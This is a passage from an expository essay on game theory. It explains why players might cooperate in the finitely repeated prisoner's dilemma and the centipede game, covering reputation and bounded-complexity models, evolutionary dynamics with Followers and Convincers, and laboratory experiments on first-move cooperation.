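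Ann and a self-interested Ben make the same moves as in our earlier three-round game with mistaken beliefs. There, Ann was certain that Ben would defect in round one and had to come up with an explanation when he cooperated. Here, she knows that he will cooperate in round one whichever kind of player he is, so she learns nothing from his move. She cooperates in return because she was already unsure, before the game, which kind he was. We can therefore use the model to explain how rational players come to make these moves, but not what Ann should think after a move to which she had given zero probability.

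A defender of constant defection can accept all of this. The argument even needs backward induction, because Ben keeps imitating tit-for-tat only to avoid the constant defection that would follow if he revealed he was imitating it. But the defender can no longer be sure that a tiny doubt makes only a tiny difference. A one-in-a-million chance of tit-for-tat is enough to produce cooperation in almost every round, though the proof needs a game of well over six million rounds.

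### The right kind of doubt

Cooperation can be an equilibrium even if Ann knows that Ben is self-interested, as long as Ben doesn't know that she knows. Kreps and colleagues describe three possible situations: Ben is a tit-for-tat player, he is self-interested but Ann isn't sure of it, or he is self-interested and she knows it. Ben knows his own type but can't tell the second situation from the third. Even if the third is almost certainly the true one, Ben imitates tit-for-tat in the hope that Ann is deceived, and Ann pretends to be deceived because she earns more that way.

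Adding a fourth situation, in which Ben knows that Ann knows, changes little as long as she isn't sure that he does. Kreps and colleagues say one could keep adding such situations forever. In a long enough game, the players cooperate until near the end unless it is common knowledge that Ben is not a tit-for-tat player. The induction needs every layer of belief about rationality, so a doubt many layers up is enough to stop it.

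What a player suspects about her opponent matters more than how strongly she suspects it. Suppose Ann thinks there is a small chance that Ben cooperates in every round whatever she does. She would defect against such a player, so a self-interested Ben has no reason to imitate him, and both defect throughout.

Doubt about a player's payoffs can make cooperation an equilibrium, but it doesn't always. Kreps and colleagues consider a player who prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting his partner. If only Ben might be like this, Ann will defect in the last round, so Ben will too, and backward induction rules out cooperation in earlier rounds. If each player thinks the other might be like this, there is an equilibrium with cooperation until the last few rounds, but there are also equilibria without long-run cooperation. If Ben might instead be playing tit-for-tat, cooperation occurs in every equilibrium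 of a long game, because Ann can win back his cooperation by cooperating first. Andreoni and Miller tested this model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

### Settling for nearly the best

Radner relaxed the definition of equilibrium rather than the assumptions about players' information. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), he found that competing firms that are satisfied with profits close to what their best responses would earn can collude if their industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms.

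Ann and Ben would need little of this tolerance to cooperate. If both play grim trigger, the only profitable deviation is to defect in round ten, which gains T − R, or 2 points. That is 0.2 points per round in a ten-round game and 0.02 in a game of 100 rounds. Nash told Flood and Dresher that this pair of strategies was very nearly at equilibrium.

The shortfall looks small because we have averaged it over rounds that are already finished. In round ten, Ann chooses between 5 points and 3, and the earlier rounds don't affect that choice. Suppose that in each round we require her plan for the remaining rounds to be within 0.2 points per round of the best possible one. In the last round in which the players cooperate, each could gain 2 points by defecting, so at least ten rounds must remain, counting that one. Players with this tolerance can cooperate through round 91 of a 100-round game, but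 only in round one of a ten-round game.

The moves we have been trying to explain can also occur in a near-equilibrium. Suppose Ben plans to cooperate in round one and then always defect, while Ann is a Follower who will cooperate in round two and no later. Ben's plan is the best reply to Ann's. She gets 13 points but would get 14 by always defecting. This pair is closer to equilibrium than two grim trigger players. But Ben's first move doesn't surprise Ann, and she knows he will defect in round two. She cooperates in that round only because she doesn't mind losing a point.

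That is the main weakness of the approach. Salizzoni and colleagues describe the shortfall as a payoff that the player must be willing to forgo and never recovers. If working out a better plan takes Ann more than 2 points' worth of effort, she has a good reason to forgo the payoff. But in our game she has already done the thinking, and we assumed that she wants as many points as she can get.

### Players who can't count to ten

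Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) keeps strict maximization and full information about the game but limits how complicated the players' strategies may be.

He measures complexity with a *finite automaton*, a simple model of a computer that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its state determines its move, and its state together with the opponent's move determines its next state. Constant defection needs one state, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger need two each.

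Suppose that Ann and Ben each choose an automaton with at most nine states to play the ten-round game for them. If Ben chooses grim trigger, Ann would like to cooperate nine times and then defect. This takes ten states, because an automaton that returns to an earlier state while Ben keeps cooperating will repeat what it did after that state. With nine states, the best she can do is defect from round nine on, which gives her 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points. She also gets 30 by playing grim trigger, so it is an exact Nash equilibrium for both to play it.

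Neyman showed that players can cooperate in equilibrium even when the limits on their states are far larger than the number of rounds, N. *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* restates the result. For any whole number *k*, every sufficiently long game in which both limits lie between the *k*-th root of N and N to the power *k* has an equilibrium that gives the players an average within 1/*k* of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With limits far larger than N, the players could easily count the rounds if they had nothing else to keep track of. But the equilibrium strategies include long, unpredictable sequences of moves that the opponent has to match, which uses up the states needed for counting.

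A later theorem in the same survey requires a limit on only the smaller automaton, and that limit can grow with the length of the game at any rate slower than exponential. But if both automata are exponentially large, the equilibria are again those of the ordinary game. In the ten-round game, 1,023 states are enough to carry out any strategy, because a player might have to respond to 1,023 different records of the opponent's moves.

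The limit in our nine-state example is hard to take literally, because a player can count ten rounds with pencil and paper. It is more plausible as a limit on how much a player can prepare for. Neyman observes that the number of strategies in a game of 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books, so nobody chooses from the full list. But a defender of the induction can reply that "defect in round ten" is among the easiest strategies to describe. The automata equilibria also don't help Ann with an unexpected move. Two grim trigger players expect each other to cooperate in round one, and if she defects there, her automaton defects for the rest of the game.

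We can also limit how many possibilities a player can distinguish when she reasons about the other's reasoning. Even if it is common knowledge that both players maximize their expected points, such players may find it best to cooperate until the later part of the game. In long enough games, they must cooperate if they give positive probability to everything consistent with their own analysis. In Stuart's result, a similar assumption brought back constant defection. The results presumably differ because players with limited reasoning can't follow the chain of beliefs to its end, so they always have some doubt, which can make cooperation worthwhile.

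### When the players don't share a deadline

The induction starts from a last possible round that both players know. In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), Neyman shows that if the length of the game is only almost common knowledge, there are subgame-perfect equilibria in which the players get almost as much as they would from constant cooperation. He assumes that the players always know the number of rounds, N, to within a fixed margin, which is a single round in an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. With probability 1 − ε, they know N exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for about εN layers. N is also extremely unlikely to be far from its average.

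For example, if N is 1,000 and ε is 1 percent, the players have about ten layers, but backward induction from round 1,000 would need 999.

Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, note that such a construction must leave some chance, possibly very small, that the game will last arbitrarily long. This fits Kavka's observation that the induction needs only a commonly known upper limit on the number of rounds.

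Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, uses a simpler model to explain why uncertainty about the other player's deadline stops cooperation from unravelling. Two partners decide in each round whether to help each other. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the partner 3. The game ends when either partner leaves, and each knows only his or her own leaving date. Suppose Ann will leave after round ten. If she helps in round nine, she loses 1 point but keeps Ben's goodwill, so he will help her in round ten unless he is also leaving after that round. She should therefore help in round nine if there is at least a one-in-three chance that he plans to stay longer. She stops helping only in her own last round.

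With these payoffs, the simple plan can't be an equilibrium if there is a chance of one-half or more that a shared event sets both deadlines, making the two leave at the same time. Salmi finds another equilibrium that works whenever this chance is below one. As their deadlines approach, the players begin to choose at random whether to stop helping. A partner who is still helping is then more likely to have a later deadline, which gives the other a reason to continue. If the relationship is long enough on average, the partners get almost the full benefit of cooperation.

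This relaxes the assumptions less than Kreps and colleagues do, because Salmi's model leaves no possibility that a player is irrational. Each player even knows a date by which the game must end, but no such date is common knowledge. Salmi notes that the model also fits players who know the game's length but can't be sure that their opponents noticed it.

Relaxing common knowledge of the deadline removes the assumption that made Ben's cooperation in round one interesting, because Ann then expects him to cooperate. If they have just heard together that there will be ten rounds, the relaxed model doesn't apply.

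### Making defection less attractive

Milchtaich and Weiss still assume that the players know the number of rounds, but change what the players want. In one of their models, each round in which both players cooperate makes them care less about their own points and more about the average of both players' points. If either player fails to cooperate, both become completely selfish again.

Suppose Ann puts some weight on her own points and the rest on the pair's average, and each cooperative round reduces the weight on her own points by one-sixth. After nine rounds, that weight is about 0.19. Defecting on Ben in round ten would give her 5 points and the pair an average of 2.5, which she values at about 2.98. Cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates. She has no reason to defect earlier, since she would lose Ben's cooperation in the later rounds.

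This model describes many friendships better than the standard one, but it drops our assumption that each player cares only about their total payoff. Cooperation by only one player also doesn't change either player's preferences, so if Ann defects in round one and Ben cooperates, both remain as selfish as before.

Salizzoni and colleagues keep the players selfish and add a neutral intermediary. After each round, both players may leave a deposit with the intermediary, who returns it at the end if nobody has deviated. If Ann has more than 2 points on deposit when round ten begins, she would lose more than she gains by defecting in that round. She makes each deposit voluntarily because missing one would end cooperation. Salizzoni and colleagues show that deposits can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of only two or three rounds. However, somebody has to enforce the refund rule, and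 the original game has nobody to do that.

### Using the same rule in every round

The remaining proposals leave the game as it is and change what counts as a solution. One of them, *simple Nash equilibrium*, is the concept behind Seven's earlier result on grim trigger. A player follows her rule with the same probability in every round, and both players can follow grim trigger for certain if and only if

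(N − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

The 2 comes from averaging over the rounds. Suppose Ann follows the rule in each round with a probability slightly below one. Her first lapse is then about equally likely to come in any round. She gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, of which there are (N − 1)/2 on average. In the ten-round game, she would gain 2 points and lose 9 on average. With three rounds, she would gain 2 and lose 2, which is why cooperation is just possible there. If she made lapses more likely, the first one would tend to come earlier and she would lose more points.

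The centipede game shows how much the requirement changes. At her last turn, Ann can take 4 points or accept 3. Seven finds an equilibrium in which she always accepts 3 and Ben always continues. To take the 4 points more often, she would also have to end the game more often at her first turn, where she would get only 2.

A person who follows habits without noticing how many rounds remain may well behave like this. Ann does notice, and the rules of her game allow her to treat round ten differently. Requiring her not to do so rules out the first step of the induction by definition, so a defender of defection has no reason to accept the requirement. In Seven, a player who departs from grim trigger defects while cooperation lasts but cooperates once it has broken down, so the theorem doesn't compare grim trigger with constant defection. That omission does no harm here, since Ann would get only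 14 points by always defecting against grim trigger.

### Judging an agreement by its worst case

*One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) drops the requirement that the players' strategies be best replies. Instead, the players can make a tacit agreement that nobody enforces. Each player judges the agreement by her worst payoff from keeping it, assuming that the other player breaks it only in ways that benefit him. An agreement is an *optimin* if no other agreement would raise one player's worst payoff without lowering the other's.

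*Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* applies this to the repeated dilemma and proposes tit-for-tat as an agreement that generally qualifies. Its figure of 297 points for 100 rounds, mentioned earlier, is guaranteed only if a betrayer would defect in the last round alone. But Ann could defect in round 98, cooperate in round 99 while Ben retaliates, and defect again in round 100. She would get 301 points, more than the 300 for keeping the agreement, and Ben would get 296. Under grim trigger, Ben would never return to cooperating, so Ann wouldn't gain from this betrayal, and the guarantee is 297 if the players don't randomize. For ten rounds, tit-for-tat guarantees 26 points and grim trigger 27. Both are far above the 10 points from constant defection, so the correction doesn't weaken the case for cooperating.

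Optimin is a reasonable standard for cautious people deciding what to agree on. It doesn't contradict the standard argument, because Ismail presents it as a non-equilibrium concept and accepts that each player could gain by breaking the agreement. A player who has concluded that Ben will keep to grim trigger can still get 32 points by defecting in round ten, and optimin gives her no reason not to.

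It is also unclear what Ann should infer from Ben's first move. Under either agreement, she expected him to cooperate, and she broke the agreement by defecting. If they had agreed on grim trigger, both would now defect for the remaining nine rounds. If they had agreed on tit-for-tat, Ann would cooperate in round two because Ben cooperated in round one, and Ben would defect because she defected. They would keep alternating in this way and finish with 25 points each.

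## Do players who respond to a first cooperative move survive in an evolving population?

So far Ann and Ben have chosen their strategies by reasoning about each other. A strategy can also become common because the people who use it do well and others copy them. Binmore called the first route to an equilibrium *eductive* and the second *evolutive*. The second requires no reasoning, so we can ask a simpler question about Ann's reply. If some people in a population are Followers, who answer a cooperative first move with cooperation, do they multiply or die out?

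Binmore hoped that selection could explain why people often behave as if they were rational. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, he thought that norms and rules of thumb spread by imitation, and argued that people with inconsistent preferences would be at a disadvantage. Sugden objected that each person has many such rules. A rule can spread because it works well with some rules even though it works badly with others, so selection among rules doesn't guarantee that people will be sensible. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, selection may also never settle down.

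### Selection and mutation in one equation

Lindgren and Verendel model an infinite population in which everybody uses one fixed strategy against everybody else. The share xᵢ of players who use strategy *i* changes over time at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(sᵢ − s − ε) + ε/n.

Here sᵢ is the average score of the players who use strategy *i*, and s is the average score of the whole population. The term xᵢ(sᵢ − s) describes selection. A strategy spreads if it scores above average and shrinks if it scores below. Players abandon strategy *i* at the rate εxᵢ, where ε is the mutation rate. Everyone who abandons a strategy switches to one of the n strategies at random, which adds ε/n to each. Without mutation, the equation is the *replicator equation*, and a strategy that nobody uses can never appear because its xᵢ is zero.

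Lindgren and Verendel fix R at 1 and S at 0, so T lies between 1 and 2 and P between 0 and 1. Dividing Ann and Ben's payoffs by 3 gives T = 1.67 and P = 0.33. Lindgren and Verendel's ten-round example has T = 1.33 and P = 0.2, so two constant defectors get 2 points each and two constant cooperators get 10 each.

### Without mutation, cooperation dies out

The best-known simulation of this kind, by Robert Axelrod, seemed to show that cooperation was the fitter behavior. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributes this result to the strategies Axelrod included, which had many equilibria with full cooperation and none with constant defection. Lindgren and Verendel give a small example of the same effect, in which players can plan to cooperate only for zero, five or ten rounds. Each plan is an equilibrium against itself because nobody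 can stop one round earlier than the others.

Nachbar ran new simulations that kept the equilibria of the full game. Defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, but a population could "pseudo converge", seeming to settle while partial cooperation lasted for a long time. He also showed that in two-round games cooperation dies out from any mixed starting population.

*Evolutionary stability in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Cressman, 1996) extended the result to any known number of rounds. Cressman proved that mutual defection is stable and that any mixed population converges to a Nash equilibrium strategy, but which one depends on the starting mixture. This matters for Ann because once nobody cooperates first, a Follower and a constant defector make the same moves and get the same score, so selection can't remove the remaining Followers.

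### Conditional cooperators on their own

Lindgren and Verendel first let only eleven conditional cooperators compete, one for each number of rounds from zero to ten that a player might be willing to cooperate. The zero-round strategy is constant defection.

The population starts with everybody willing to cooperate for all ten rounds. A player who stops cooperating after nine gets 10.33 points against such opponents, while the others get 10. At this stage a constant defector would get only 3.13. But once most players stop after nine rounds, stopping after eight earns more points, and cooperation keeps ending earlier, as in backward induction, until constant defection dominates.

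What happens next depends on the mutation rate. At the higher of the two rates that Lindgren and Verendel illustrate, cooperation repeatedly returns and collapses. At the lower rate, ε = 1/4,096, it never returns, and a rough calculation shows why. Among constant defectors, a conditional cooperator loses P in round one and defects afterwards, so selection shrinks each cooperative strategy's share at the rate P, while mutation adds ε/n. These effects balance when the share is about ε/(nP), which here is 0.011 percent, or 0.11 percent for all ten cooperative strategies together. If the ten were evenly spread, cooperating would earn more than defecting only once they made up about 6 percent of the population.

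Lindgren and Verendel prove that for this set of strategies the defecting state is always stable if mutation is rare enough, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Without mutation, disturbances die away at the rate P or faster. A little mutation shifts the state slightly but doesn't make it vanish. In any mixture that has stopped changing, the share of constant defectors determines every other strategy's share, so finding the state reduces to solving one equation in one unknown. The solution moves smoothly away from 100 percent defectors as the mutation rate ε rises from zero. The rates at which disturbances die away also change smoothly, so the state remains stable for small ε.

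### How Followers let cooperation back in

The second set of strategies adds nine Followers and nine Convincers, which differ in when they stop cooperating. The table gives scores over ten rounds, with T = 1.33 and P = 0.2, for three of the 29 strategies.

| Score of | Against a constant defector | Against a Follower who stops after round nine | Against a Convincer who stops after round eight |
|---|---|---|---|
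| Constant defector | 2 | 2 | 4.26 |
| Follower who stops after round nine | 2 | 2 | 8.53 |
| Convincer who stops after round eight | 1.6 | 8.53 | 8.4 |

The Follower does at least as well as the constant defector against these three opponents, but worse against two other strategies. Ordinary conditional cooperators answer her opening defection by defecting for good, so she gets 2.93 points against them, while a constant defector would get 3.13. Against a Convincer who stops after round two, she gets 3.73 points, while a constant defector would get 4.26.

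Constant defection now fails biologists' standard test, evolutionary stability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if every rare mutant either does worse against it than it does against itself, or does equally well against it but worse against other mutants than the original strategy does. Followers and constant defectors both get 2 points in every one of these encounters, so followers are neutral mutants, which selection neither helps nor hurts.

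Lindgren and Verendel find that with Followers and Convincers in the population, this game never settles at full defection at either mutation rate. The cycle runs like this:

1. Nearly everybody always defects. Mutation keeps producing Followers, and selection doesn't remove them. If nothing else happened, mutation would spread the population almost evenly over the ten strategies that never cooperate first, and nine of those are Followers.
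2. At a critical share of Followers, Convincers begin to do better than constant defectors. If Followers are evenly spread over the possible stopping rounds, that share is about 10 percent.
3. The new Convincers make Followers more successful in turn, since a Follower gets about twice as much from a Convincer as a constant defector does. Both groups grow, and the average score rises.
4. Cooperation then unravels from the last round, as it did among the conditional cooperators. Players who stop a round earlier than the rest keep winning until constant defection dominates again and Followers have to build up from a low level.

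With these payoffs, a population of only Followers could not be in equilibrium, because anyone would gain by cooperating first. When there are only a few Followers among many defectors, cooperating first isn't profitable. The Followers survive because their readiness to return cooperation doesn't lower their payoff while nobody cooperates first, and it earns them a lot when enough Convincers appear.

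This doesn't make Ann's reply rational in the sense of the earlier sections, because nobody in the model forms a belief about why the opponent cooperated. A Follower's reply succeeds if a large enough share of the people who cooperate first are Convincers, which is the same comparison Ann had to make when she weighed Convincers against conditional cooperators. The model also gives a reason why those proportions change over time. Someone who meets a cooperative opening just as an outbreak begins should probably cooperate in return, but the same reply does badly late in the collapse, when the remaining cooperators are about to stop.

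### Payoffs, game length and the starting population

Lindgren and Verendel have no proof for the larger set. They tested stability numerically over a grid of payoffs, for games of five, six and seven rounds, at ever smaller mutation rates. The defecting state becomes stable for more payoffs as mutation gets rarer, but the boundary converges, and an unstable region remains where P and T are both low. A low P means the Convincer loses little in the two rounds when it cooperates alone. A low T presumably helps because it reduces what constant defectors gain from exploiting a Convincer twice. Ann and Ben's game has a higher P and a higher T than the ten-round example, which moves it toward the stable region.

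Longer games enlarge the region in which cooperation keeps returning, presumably for the same reason that Ben could justify cooperating first with a smaller chance of facing a Follower in longer games.

For some payoffs, a stable defecting state and a stable cycle both exist, and the starting population determines which one we see. A population that begins with cooperators can cycle forever, even though it would have stayed close to constant defection if it had started there. So finding a stable defecting state isn't enough to show that evolution leads to it.

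Lindgren and Verendel counted a population as cycling if its average score repeatedly rose at least 5 percent above that of constant defection, which in the ten-round example means 2.1 points out of a possible 10. Many outbreaks of cooperation went far above that, but the fraction of each cycle with substantial cooperation shrinks towards zero as the mutation rate ε falls. In the limit, everybody is defecting almost all the time. This happens because followers build up at a speed roughly proportional to ε, so halving it roughly doubles the wait for an outbreak but doesn't double the outbreak's length.

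### The same dispute in other games

Ponti (2000), in *Cycles of Learning in the Centipede Game*, had found something similar for the centipede game. He proved that populations converge to backward induction under every continuous-time process in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. When he added a small drift term, which acts much like mutation, this solution became unstable, and more so in longer games. His simulations showed recurrent phases of cooperation, but he left open whether they would persist when mutation became negligible. Lindgren and Verendel found that in the repeated dilemma the cooperative phases do persist for some payoffs, though they take up less and less of the time.

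Theorems about the effect of rare mutation point in different directions. Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, proved that in games where players move one at a time, backward induction is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when mutation is rare and populations are large. He assumed that the expected number of mutations in each generation doesn't fall to zero, and *Evolutionary Stability for Large Populations and Backward Induction* later dropped that assumption. Gintis, Cressman and Ruijgrok, in *Subgame Perfection in Evolutionary Dynamics with Recurrent Perturbations*, used the replicator equation with recurrent mutation and found that a population need not end up at the subgame-perfect equilibrium as the mutation rate goes to zero. In their many-player centipede game, the limit is a single equilibrium that is far from the subgame-perfect one but gives the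 same payoffs. Presumably the players still stop at the start, and the two equilibria differ only in what players would do if somebody continued.

Hart's model uses finite populations, while the replicator equation treats them as infinite. His theorem also doesn't cover games with simultaneous moves, so it doesn't contradict the cycles in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### How much depends on the choice of strategies and mutations

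The biggest weakness of Lindgren and Verendel's result is that they picked the 29 strategies by hand, out of about 10^308. They had good reason to choose this set, because repeatedly deleting its weakly dominated strategies leaves only strategies that defect throughout. They therefore didn't build in cooperation as Axelrod had. But their Convincers can invite cooperation only in the first two rounds, and their Followers can accept an invitation only in round two. The full game also includes players who would issue or accept an invitation in round five, and players who would accept one and exploit it at once. It is hard to guess whether adding them all would strengthen or damp the cycles.

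There is some reason to expect instability in richer strategy sets. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game can be undermined by some sequence of mutants, and populations with unlimited strategies move between equilibria with different levels of cooperation. Followers and then Convincers are such a sequence. The parallel is limited, because the ten-round game has finitely many strategies and players defect throughout in every equilibrium. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) found stable cycles with substantial cooperation among just three strategies (always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat), even when mutation ran in only one direction between two of them. None of those strategies counts rounds, though, so cooperation can't unravel backward from the last round.

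The equation's mutation term is a second weak point, because it makes a constant defector as likely to turn into a Convincer with a nine-round plan as into any particular kind of Follower. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) replaced uniform mutation with reasonable alternatives in two well-known models, one of them a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and got less cooperation in both. If Convincers rarely arose, Followers would have to wait much longer for one to appear.

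### Players who sample, and players who reason

Changing how people learn can matter even more than changing the strategies. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) studies the one-round game, where defecting is always better. People try each action *k* times, each time against a new opponent, and then adopt whichever had the higher average payoff. If *k* is one, everybody ends up defecting. If *k* is two or more and the gains from defecting aren't too large, the population still settles at cooperating between 28 and 50 percent of the time.

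Cooperation can survive because some players are lucky in whom they meet when they test each action. Suppose a small share *x* of people cooperate. With one trial of each action, cooperating looks better only if you meet a cooperator while testing cooperation and a defector while testing defection. The probability of this is *x*(1 − *x*), which is less than *x*, so cooperation shrinks. With two trials, you have two chances to meet a cooperator, so the probability rises to about 2*x* and cooperation grows. With T = 1.33 and P = 0.2, it stops growing at about 28 percent.

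A more recent model by Lenaerts and colleagues (2024), summarized in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds some reasoning to the evolving players of a centipede game. Each player has two traits: the step at which she would stop if she didn't think about the other player, and the number of steps of reasoning she can apply to that intention. Her beliefs may also be wrong. Intermediate depth of reasoning evolves together with an optimistic bias about what others will do, and the resulting players behave much like people in experiments. Earlier models without reasoning could also match the experiments, but only if selection was weak.

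The follow-up, *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025), compares biased and unbiased reasoners directly and finds that optimism does well when continuing promises large gains. An optimist in Ann's position would more readily take Ben's cooperation as the start of longer cooperation. In a population of such people she would often be right, which gives her a better reason to cooperate in round two than most of the arguments from pure rationality did.

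## What do people do and believe after an opponent's unexpected first move?

Whether Ann does well to return Ben's cooperation depends on how many of the people who cooperate first would reward her for it. Experimenters can measure this for particular groups, usually university students playing for money. Players may cooperate because they are confused or care about something other than points, so frequent cooperation doesn't show that cooperating is rational. But experimenters can also ask players what they expect, and check whether their moves are best replies to those expectations and whether the expectations are accurate. The experiments that do this are close to Ann's situation but don't quite reproduce it.

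### A computer that turns down a sure payoff

Ghosh and colleagues had 50 students at the University of Groningen play short games against a computer that often opened with a move that backward induction rules out. They told the students that the computer always played a best reply to some plan it assumed they would follow, and didn't learn from earlier games. So the students knew that an odd first move was not a mistake, and that they couldn't build up cooperation over several games.

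The games included Reny's, where backward induction and forward induction lead to opposite choices after an unexpected first move. The computer moved first and often turned down 3 points. If the student then continued, the computer could take 2 points or continue for a chance at 4. The table compares this game with two others the students played.

| Game | The computer turned down | It could take at its next turn | Backward induction | Forward induction |
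|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reny's game | 3 | 2 | Stop | Go on |
| Centipede | 2 | 3 | Stop | Stop |
| Reny's game without the computer's first move | Nothing | 2 | Stop | Stop |

Few of the students seem to have used forward induction. Of the 50, 42 went on at least as often in Reny's game as in the centipede, which is consistent with forward induction. But if the computer's first move had been their reason for going on, they should have gone on less often in the shortened game, which left that move out. Only six did, four of them only slightly less often, and 24 went on more often in the shortened game than in the full one.

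Ghosh and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. Suppose a student thinks that the computer treats her last move as a coin flip, which would give the computer either 4 points or 1. Continuing is then worth 2.5 points to the computer, which is more than the 2 it could take in Reny's game but less than the 3 it could take in the centipede. She would therefore go on in Reny's game and stop in the centipede, without considering what the computer had turned down. Several students gave reasons like this when asked afterwards how they had expected the computer to move. One student, whose reasoning was closer to forward induction, wrote that when the computer seemed not to expect sensible play from him or her, "I took a risk and I won a lot more."

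The students also played versions of the three games in which their own last choice did not affect their points, so backward induction allowed any move. The results were similar. In this version of Reny's game, 12 students continued more often than in its shortened form, and 17 continued less often.

The experiment therefore gives little sign that people predict an opponent's next move from what the opponent gave up earlier, and Ghosh and colleagues don't treat it as conclusive either way. The students met each game eight times, so the computer's first move can't have surprised them for long. A wrong choice also lost them little money, since each point was worth 4 cents on top of a fixed payment of 10 euros. In some rounds, the experimenters also asked students what they had thought the computer would do next, but the paper analyzes only the choices.

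### Asking second movers what they now believe

Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, measured players' beliefs directly. The 120 players, all undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, kept the same role for 15 rounds and faced a randomly chosen opponent in each. Half of them played this three-move centipede.

| How the game ends | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
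|---|---|---|
| First mover leaves at once | 20 | 10 |
| Second mover stops | 10 | 40 |
| First mover takes the larger share | 40 | 30 |
| First mover passes | 25 | 45 |

By backward induction, the first mover leaves at once. Staying in is rational only if the first mover expects the second mover to continue and plans to take the 40. A second mover with strong belief in the first mover's rationality must therefore conclude that the first mover has this expectation and plan.

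Each second mover chose a move, then gave the percentage chance of each combination of what the first mover might have planned and what he might have expected of her. If he had stayed in, the experimenter told her so and asked for new percentages. As we saw, a bet offered before play can't always reveal such beliefs.

Second movers are seldom certain of the one rational explanation for an unexpected first move. Wang concludes that, after a first mover has left the backward induction path, others can hardly believe that he is rational and thinks they are rational too. The test is strict, because someone 95 percent confident in the rational explanation would fail it. The second movers had also committed to a move before learning what the first mover did, so the experiment can't show whether their new beliefs would have changed their choices.

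The other 60 students played a version in which the two players always shared 50 points. The chances that would make staying in or continuing worthwhile were the same as before, but cooperation no longer increased the total. In this version, first movers stayed in less often and second movers continued less often. Over the 15 rounds, second movers' initial certainty that the first mover was rational and thought them rational also rose steadily. It didn't rise in the version with a growing total.

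Wang's explanation is that some players value a larger total for the pair and that others know this. We considered this as a possible explanation of Ben's cooperation. It would also explain why practice alone doesn't teach people to trust backward induction in such games, since someone who stays in may have a goal that the payoffs leave out.

Players in both roles and both versions usually chose best replies to their own stated expectations, at rates not significantly below 80 percent. So departures from backward induction in this experiment came at least partly from players' expectations of each other, not only from failures to calculate.

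### Who cooperates first?

The clearest evidence on first moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from Embrey and colleagues. They reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 players and then ran their own at New York University. A player in the new experiment completed 20 or 30 *matches*, each a whole repeated game against one opponent.

Each player earned 51 points per round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. With the "easy" payoffs, a player earned 63 points for defecting on a cooperator and 22 for cooperating with a defector. With the "difficult" payoffs, these were 87 and 5. Matches lasted four or eight rounds. The table includes the grim-trigger threshold we used earlier for Ben's opening move.

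| Payoffs and length | Chance of grim trigger needed | First-round cooperation, matches 1–15 | First-round cooperation, matches 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs that gave the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game the same threshold. Over the whole experiment, first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it harder to reason backward through more rounds, which would predict more first-round cooperation in the eight-round game. In the five earlier experiments too, most of the effect of length disappeared once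 Embrey and colleagues accounted for the threshold.

A rational player who is unsure about her opponent should respond to exactly this threshold, and the players acted roughly as she would, though they needn't have calculated anything. The 20 to 29 percent who cooperated first in the difficult four-round game are less surprising than the threshold of 100 percent suggests, because someone who planned to cooperate for three rounds and defect in the fourth would have gained on average if the chance of a grim-trigger opponent was above 49 percent.

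One of the earlier experiments, by Pedro Dal Bó, included two-round games. By the last match, 13 or 14 percent of players cooperated in the first round, depending on the payoffs. Common belief in rationality before play rules out all cooperation in these games, so most players behaved as the theory requires, but we can't infer from their behavior whether they held that belief.

### How slowly cooperation unravels

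Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether people learn to follow backward induction. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that players began defecting earlier as they gained experience, but Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that players began later. In their ten-round games, the average round of the first defection rose from 1.5 in the first match to 5.5 in the last.

Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that players learn two things. Many switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting in their first match, but with experience they learn to cooperate conditionally. In the new experiment, the share of play consistent with a conditionally cooperative strategy, counting constant defection as one, rose from 60 percent in the first match to 85 percent in the last. As players stop defecting at random in early rounds, the first defection comes later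 on average. Meanwhile, players who already cooperate conditionally learn to stop cooperating sooner.

Both changes occurred in the easy eight-round game. First-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent. Among pairs in which neither player defected in round one, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier with every ten matches. Cooperation fell towards zero in the last round, and then in the round before it.

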